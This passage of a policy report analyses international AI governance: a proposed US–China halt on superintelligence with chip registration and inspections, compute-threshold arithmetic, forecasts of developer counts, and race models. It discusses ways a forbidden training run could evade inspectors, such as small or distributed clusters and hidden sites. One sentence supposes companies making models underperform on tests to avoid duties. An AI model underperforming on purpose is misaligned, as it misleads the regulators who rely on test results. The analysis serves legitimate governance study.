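Scher's group considers China's participation essential. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Epoch AI's September scores for Moonshot and Mistral suggest broadly similar gaps. A halt by both countries would therefore give them some time, though not decades, to recruit others.

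Certification could include both the United States and China without putting either country's officials inside the other's companies. However, the organisation would have to judge American and Chinese regulators, and smaller members might hesitate to fail either country's regulators because of the trade they would lose.

Scher's draft could be the most dangerous for non-members. It allows members to take "protective actions" against superintelligence projects, and cites the UN Charter's right to self-defence as grounds for acting pre-emptively. A member suspected of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and the co-authors hope this is fast enough for other members to wait for a ruling. But the procedure covers only disputes between members, so a member could start a war by mistaking a non-member's ordinary data centre for a forbidden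 project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest working up to one in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. The US–China incident channel could be one such measure, though neither government has suggested it will lead to a halt.

### Checking a limit on training

Many people who want inspections have called for an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's leaders and UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an agency of this kind in 2023. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets out a version in which the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate the agreement. Chips would report directly to the agency how much computation they had done, and members would turn agreed limits into law.

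Today's chips cannot report their own use securely enough for rival governments to trust the reports. Scher's draft therefore relies on inspectors and combines several kinds of checks, because each kind would miss some forms of cheating.

**Declaring chips and data centres.** Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

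**Confirming location and number.** Inspectors would visit the declared sites and compare what they found with the register. A government could still fail to declare a whole building, so inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's growing domestic supply chain would make tracking harder.

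Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find. Governments would have to reconstruct where they went from sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They would also need an arrangement for Taiwan, which would struggle to sign a treaty because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

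So that inspectors could check what a cluster was used for, a developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could allow only methods on an agreed list. They could also ask for copies of the model during training.

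Inspectors would have to make sure that the remaining chips were running existing models, not secretly training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running models does, so slow connections between chips could prevent large-scale training but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If none of these checks gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

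Cameras, power meters and on-site inspectors are already available, although nobody has combined them into a tested system for rival governments. Chips that could securely report their use from a distance would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that a mechanism able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, Scher's group knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Developers would then have to install the mechanisms, and Scher's group thinks retrofitting existing chips could take one or two years if governments were already tracking them.

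Some violations would involve research rather than large training runs, so American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and companies could not use non-disclosure agreements to silence them.

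**Intelligence and surprise inspections.** The United States and China would each keep using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence to look for undeclared sites, and promise not to interfere with the other's efforts. If either found a suspicious building, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would receive at most twenty of these inspections a year.

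A serious flaw in the draft is that the council can approve a surprise inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would have to decide how to respond without knowing what was in the building.

### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

The difficulty of inspection depends heavily on where governments set the limit. The figures that follow are arithmetic based on round numbers. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40% of that. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one chip does:

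10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 790 chip-years, or the equivalent of about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 320 chips for 90 days.

The table also shows how many sites inspectors might have to cover in a hypothetical country with a million such chips, if the owners split the chips among sites just large enough to complete a forbidden run in 90 days.

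| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year | Maximum number of 90-day sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 31 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 310 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 79 | 3,100 |

Many data centres are much larger than this, so the real number of sites would be lower. But lowering the limit tenfold could still increase the number of sites large enough to break it by up to ten times. If inspectors visited each site four times a year, the low end of the range for enrichment halls, they would make about 1,240 visits a year under a 10^25 limit and 12,400 under a 10^24 limit. Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear inspectorate does about 110 inspections a year.

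Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Someone could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a year with 79 chips, and might escape notice.

The draft therefore requires registration of any cluster above 16 chips, even though such a low limit would be hard to enforce. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher's group assumes faster, less precise calculations and 50% utilization, which reduces the time to two years. Either way, a developer with one small unregistered cluster would make slow progress.

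### Objections and replies

A government could hide a site from its own inspectors and from foreign ones. Scher and colleagues accept that registration might not be enough if a state deliberately undermined it, and they rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to expose large projects. In 2025 they thought there were probably no large secret state-run AI facilities yet, which is one reason they want governments to act soon.

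Scher's draft would allow inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and use more automated monitoring there. This might persuade armed forces to accept the agreement, but a military site is one of the most likely places for a government to hide a forbidden training run.

Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 3,200 chips for 90 days now would need about 1,070 next year and 360 the year after. A single invention can have a larger effect. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

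Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. Scher's group thinks that if governments did only this, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, so the group would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but consider it necessary. It would be the hardest part of their plan to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without attracting attention.

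Critics also worry that such a system could help governments control their citizens, because it tracks researchers and puts computing power in places the state can monitor. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, a private company might build superintelligence that only one to ten people control. They propose limiting the authorities' powers and increasing transparency to reduce abuse, but an authoritarian member could easily ignore both measures at home.

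Distributed training, in which a developer splits one training run across several sites, would make small clusters more dangerous. On the assumptions in the table, about twenty clusters of 16 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if linking them caused no loss of speed. The chips would cost around $10 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could afford.

Scher's draft would count clusters that work together as a single cluster, which their owner would have to register. It would also limit the memory in unregistered clusters, monitor chip sales and ban research into training methods that work across scattered sites. With today's methods, slow links between the clusters would waste much of their computing power. But counting the clusters as one would not help inspectors find them, and the draft leaves chips in small clusters largely untracked.

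The proposals differ in how they would protect trade secrets. Under certification, only a developer's own national regulator would need access to the company's internal information. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage over an IAEA-style agency, and warn that states might try to use international monitoring to obtain a rival's technology. However, other countries would depend more on what the regulator chose to report.

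Scher's group proposes letting inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, with a record of what they looked at, and forbidding them to take storage devices away. An inspector could still remember a useful method from the training code, which is among an AI developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants, by contrast, can usually do their work without seeing the most secret parts of a centrifuge.

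The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. This would reassure each government that the body was not hiding a violation, but a developer would have to assume that its rival's government could read anything it submitted. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the plan.

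## What changes as the number of companies grows

A forum that can keep track of six frontier developers might be unable to keep track of twenty. A model of any given ability gets cheaper to build every year, which tends to increase the number of developers a forum must follow, but the most capable model of the day gets more expensive, which tends to reduce it.

### What could bring in more developers

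Better training methods help newcomers most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry made computation 7.5 times as effective over the period it covers. Private methods also matter, since one developer may need up to 61 times as much computation as another to reach the same capability. The gains are largest below the frontier, where companies use new methods to build smaller and cheaper models.

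In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect newcomers to close in on the leaders too. Each extra unit of computation improves a model's predictions by less than the one before, so they argue that even a company whose spending grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if the gap shrinks, regulators may need many more developers to comply, or may have to enforce their rules through the chips. In late 2026 there was little sign of the gap shrinking. American releases had widened the lead over China again, and in September the closest company from a third country was seventeen months behind.

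A newcomer can also save work by adapting a model whose weights are public, or by training on the outputs of a stronger one. Owners of scattered chips can also train a model together, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that this will matter more if today's open-weight developers stop publishing. But leading companies can use similar techniques to combine several data centres when no single site has enough electricity.

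Governments are also paying for newcomers. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models and planned to drop the weaker ones until two remained. No state-backed company from either country has yet come within a year of the frontier.

### What keeps them out

The main barrier to entry is the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. It puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1 million and xAI at 0.6 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

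Passing a fixed threshold costs far less than keeping up with these companies. Under the assumptions used earlier for treaty limits, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Those chips would have cost around $100 million in 2025, or 0.2% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. A newcomer may be able to rent them instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with most of their hardware.

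Takeovers can also reduce the number of competitors, sometimes without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped trying to build the best models. Epoch still lists Inflection among developers that have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

American chip controls limit entry from China in particular. The rule of 16 November 2026 covers chips for data centres anywhere that rent out computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters need a licence if a site, or a group of linked sites, would give such companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

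That limit would constrain a company trying to lead, but it leaves ample computing power to train a single good model. Running all year at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. They could do the computation used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in less than six months, though Moonshot would need other chips to run experiments and serve customers.

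The rule could still hurt Chinese AI developers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. But enforcement of export controls has been patchy. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

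The controls could tighten or loosen within months. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, and senators want to make allies match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). But Trump seemed keen to let American companies keep selling China less advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

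### How many models, and how many companies

Forecasters have tried to project the number of AI models, which is easier than projecting the number of companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of a run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it was in the past, and counts the models above a given compute threshold. Its three scenarios differ in how many companies invest and how much.

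| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

Another forecast from 2025 used Epoch's data on releases from 2017 to 2023 to project how many models would be trained at each level of compute. Its 90% ranges for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The projected number above either threshold grew faster each year. But when the forecast counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

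These forecasts can only be checked roughly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. Its list gives no compute figure for several of the strongest models, so the true number above 10^26 may have been higher. Epoch's median scenario had about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. No complete count for late 2026 appears to be public.

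The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, which averaged 2.75 models per company overall. At that ratio, 103 to 306 models would come from about 37 to 111 companies. Those company counts are probably too high, because established developers keep adding models. At the same ratio, 14 to 16 models trained with close to the compute of the largest run would come from five or six companies.

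A forum with a fixed threshold should therefore prepare for dozens of companies, while one with a relative threshold might never have many more than ten. But even the number above a relative threshold could jump, as it does in Epoch's aggressive scenario.

### Three growing burdens

More companies mean more relationships to manage, more chances of a serious accident and more places to inspect. The examples below use invented numbers to show how each of these grows.

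If eight governments each deal separately with every company, they have 48 relationships to maintain with six companies and 160 with 20. If each company instead has one lead overseer, as SWIFT does, those numbers fall to six and 20. The lead overseers still have to inform the other governments, but this adds at most 28 relationships, one for each pair of governments, however many companies there are. Twenty companies with lead overseers would therefore require at most 48 relationships in total, the same number as six companies without them.

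Accidents are harder to contain by reorganising the forum. If each company has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among n companies is 1 − 0.98^n. To hold that chance at 10% with 50 companies, a forum would have to cut each company's risk from 2% to about 0.2%. In practice the risks are not independent. Companies copy each other's methods and use the same software, so one flaw could cause several breaches at once.

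Suppose a fixed staff of inspectors can make 100 random visits a year and each company has one site. The last column of the table shows the chance that inspectors visit a given site at least once during a 30-day violation.

| Companies | Chance of at least one serious breach in a year | Visits to each site in a year | Chance of a visit during a 30-day violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20 | 82% |
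| 20 | 33% | 5 | 35% |
| 50 | 64% | 2 | 16% |

Inspectors could visit the most advanced developers more often and choose among the rest at random. The forum would then accept a greater risk of missing violations at less advanced companies. That may be reasonable if those companies can do less harm, but one with poor security might still release a dangerous open-weight model.

### More companies or more countries

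If a fifth Chinese developer came near the frontier, overseeing it would mostly be the Chinese government's responsibility, though the other members would have to decide whether they still trusted that government's reports. The first French or Saudi developer to do so would raise harder questions, including whether its government should get a vote and see what the other members had shared in confidence.

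Each new member with a veto makes agreement less likely. If every state had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, a group of two would agree 81% of the time, a group of eight 43% of the time, and the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group less than 1% of the time. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the group reaches agreement more often than that, but India's application to join shows how one member can delay a decision the others would accept.

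A forum can prepare for more companies by setting its entry rule before it knows which states will qualify. It could invite any state with a company that had come within a year of the frontier, and give that state a seat but no individual veto. The rule would also have to define where a company is based. The American chip rule is based on the headquarters of both the company and its ultimate parent, which makes it harder for a Chinese developer to avoid the rule by opening an office in Singapore.

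### What theory predicts

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of what benefits all their members. A member will pay for a shared good alone only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a joint testing centre costs $1 billion a year and prevents $6 billion of damage. With two equal members, each would gain $3 billion and would build the centre even if the other refused to help. With twenty, each would gain only $0.3 billion and would wait for someone else to pay.

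Olson's result depends on how the benefit is divided. If one of twenty members received a third of it, that member would gain $2 billion and could pay for everyone. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected in 1988 that some goods are not divided among members. A warning about a software flaw is worth as much to the twentieth country that receives it as to the second, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to provide one. As a group grows, its members should therefore be more likely to keep exchanging information than to keep sharing the cost of a restriction.

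In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental treaties could last without an outside enforcer. In his model, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members relax their own limits somewhat.

In one version all countries are identical. A unit of restraint brings every country the same benefit, and its cost to the country that provides it rises with the square of the amount. Members choose what is best for the treaty group as a whole, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. With ten countries and k members, the payoffs, in suitable units, are:

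- 10 − k + k²/2 for each member
- 9.5 − k + k² for each outsider

In a treaty of three, each member gets 11.5. If one left, the other two would remain in the treaty and the one that left would still get 11.5, so no member has a reason to leave. In a treaty of four, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. The treaty therefore shrinks to three, although each of the ten countries would get 50 if all of them stayed in. With more than ten countries, the limit is still three.

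Trade restrictions can overturn this result by making outsiders worse off, as they probably did for some countries under the Montreal Protocol. The model may also be too optimistic about AI, because an outsider's companies could take the lead as well as benefiting from the treaty without joining it. Only the United States and China are home to companies near the frontier, so the two can still make a treaty that includes every country that matters. That becomes harder once a third country has a company close behind.

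*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a race model of the developers themselves, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

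If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams then mean less safety. The table applies the formulas to e = 0.5. A team can gain a lot by cutting safety when µ is low, but less as µ rises and capability matters more.

| What each team knows | Disaster, 2 teams, µ = 1 | Disaster, 5 teams, µ = 1 | Disaster, 2 teams, µ = 5 | Disaster, 5 teams, µ = 5 |
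|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety in deciding who wins (a high µ). Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. The model also shows teams taking more risks when they know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A forum might therefore do better to share accident reports than detailed news of who is ahead.

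Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. A company slows down only if another month of delay reduces the industry's total risk by more than a certain amount, which he calls a hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

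N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how impatient the companies are. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second part grows with N because each company has more rivals to take the prize from.

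With two companies, Gan's hurdle is 5% a month, and the companies spend 11% of their computing power on this research. With three, the hurdle rises to 8.3% and the share to 50%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6% and the share is 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so those probabilities are not predictions. He initially assumes that another company adds danger only by making the others race harder. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, they may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his examples with one to five companies.

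The companies in Gan's model and the teams in Armstrong's start from equal positions, but real developers do not. A company seventeen months behind gives Anthropic much less reason to hurry than OpenAI does. The models are therefore more informative about a third or fourth company joining the leaders than about a fiftieth company crossing a fixed threshold.

In Gan's model, a common rule is much more effective than restraint by one company. If three companies had to choose the same pace, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the dangerous period, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would also slow down, but by less. Gan expects the White House Accord to do little to slow development, because its audits don't reduce what each company gains from hurrying.

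### How the cases compare

The table compares the AI arrangements with the older cases and two of the proposals. The numbers of firms and members are as of the dates given in the section on each.

| Case | Firms | Overseers | Entry rule | Access | Penalty | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Ten developers within a year of the frontier, six American and four Chinese | Two governments | The two states' agreement | None to companies | None | New companies in either country add work for its government |
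| EU AI Act | Twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP, if they sell in the EU | AI Office, for 27 states | Sales in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documents and models, up to source code | Fines, restrictions on sales | The Office has more companies to supervise |
| Seoul and Paris promises | 20 and 10 | No joint body | Signature | Whatever companies offer | Criticism | Easy to add names, but still nobody to check them |
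| Embedded evaluators | Two | Private organisations | The company's invitation | Up to employee level | Adverse publicity | Each company needs its own team |
| Enrichment inspections | Plants in six states at first | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and regional or national inspectors | The state's agreement | A few surprise visits to the cascade hall each year | Referral to the IAEA board, then the Security Council | Larger plants make losses harder to detect |
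| Argentina and Brazil | Both countries' nuclear plants | Joint agency and the IAEA | Treaty between the two | Mutual inspection | The other state can suspend the treaty | Steady so far, with few plants |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exporters in 48 states | Their own governments | Consensus of members | None | None | Buyers have fewer alternatives, but more members can block decisions |
| SWIFT | One | Belgium's central bank, for the G10 | At least a billion messages a year | Any relevant data | Orders under Belgian law | More countries get information without a veto |
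| Global banks | 29 | Seven home supervisors | A yearly score | Full supervision at home, shared findings abroad | Extra capital; hosts can refuse entry | New banks have come from existing member countries |
| Large aircraft | Two main manufacturers | Home authority, with checks by importers | Certification at home, approval abroad | Design records and test flights | Grounding | A newcomer can wait years for approval |
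| Montreal Protocol | 19 listed producers in nine countries in 1981 | Each government | Ratification | National reports, air samples | Trade restrictions on non-members | A new producer must fit within its country's limit |
| Certification of countries (proposed) | Civilian developers | National regulators, which auditors examine | Laws and a regulator that meet the standard | Audits of each regulator | Trade bans | More companies add work for regulators; more countries need audits |
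| Halt to superintelligence (proposed) | All developers | US–China council and its inspectors | Registration above 16 H100s | Sites, code and data | Sanctions or force | Smaller forbidden runs multiply the sites to inspect |

The bank and ozone arrangements coped best with new companies because each company came under a government that already had duties. They could also withhold benefits from countries or companies that stayed outside. The EU's office and the embedded evaluators, the AI forums with the most access to developers, have to do much of their work separately for each company.

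### A yearly list of AI developers

Bank regulators publish a yearly list of the most important banks, chosen by their share of the industry's activity. Governments could do something similar for AI. A forum could publish each company's average distance from the best model over its last few releases. The table uses scores from September 2026 and only each company's best model, because no average was available. The duties in the table are illustrative.

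| Level | Months behind the best | Companies | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, tests before internal use, and all duties below |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | Alibaba, Google, Moonshot, xAI | Outside tests before release, and all duties below |
| 1 | 6 to 9 | DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai | Published safety framework, incident reports |

Thinking Machines, the tenth developer within a year of the frontier, was 10.6 months behind and would not be on this list. Each home authority would apply the duties to its own companies. A new company would enter at the level its models qualified for, and a company that fell behind would move down or leave. The forum could focus on a few developers without raising a computation threshold by hand each year. The EU has to raise its threshold by hand for a similar result, because the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting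 it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training computation at the frontier has doubled about every six months, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would be only a fortieth of the largest run a year later.

California's 2025 law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to change these definitions. It must favour tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that companies can use before training starts to determine whether the law will apply to them.

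A relative list does badly on the last of these, though the forum could give each company several months' notice before new duties began. A company might also go from obscurity to the frontier in the year between two lists. The forum would need to add such a company as soon as its scores were known, or require it to give notice of a large training run, as the EU does.

Companies could also manipulate the list. Today they want high scores to attract customers, but if being listed brought heavy duties, they would have a reason to hold a model back from testing or make it underperform. The list would also miss models used only internally, and ByteDance has no score on Epoch's index. The home authority would need the power to require tests.

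A purely relative list, like the bank scores, would not change if every model became more dangerous at once. A forum could correct this by adding any company whose model reached a fixed danger threshold, such as being able to plan a major cyberattack without help, however far the company was behind the leaders. The list might then grow after all, as abilities once limited to frontier models became cheaper to develop.

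### Would a small club protect incumbents?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. AI companies could do the same. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a company with sales of $100 million, but only 0.04% at one with sales of $50 billion. Leading developers could also ask for tests that their own models have already passed.

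Chip controls raise the same suspicion between countries. Besides limiting China, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-based companies that meet reporting requirements. A developer in Brazil would need Washington's permission to get chips that an American competitor in the same country might get more easily. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls, which hold back several of Anthropic's competitors.

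Amodei argues that a careful leader benefits everyone. With a "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, he thinks the risk depends on how they build it. He also thinks a leading company can do the most to spread good practices, by attracting talent and customers, though he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the field. This argument may explain Anthropic's conduct, but it cannot reassure competitors, who have to take the leader's good intentions on trust.

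Incumbents have a better argument in the race models, where fewer equal competitors usually means less pressure to cut corners. But in Gan's model a common rule removes that pressure whether there are two companies or five. That is a reason to apply the rule to every company near the frontier rather than keep newcomers away from it. Having fewer companies would also raise prices for customers and leave governments with fewer alternatives if one model turned out to be unsafe.

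The charge is strongest against bodies that the leading companies run themselves, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It also applies to some extent to the AI Act, which gives Mistral the same four duties as OpenAI once both pass 10^25 FLOP. A graduated list would instead put the heaviest duties on the leaders, as the bank rules do, though the leaders would lobby to change the formula. Public criteria, a right of appeal and seats for countries that only use the models would make that harder. Those countries' governments have no developer to protect and would gain from cheaper competition.
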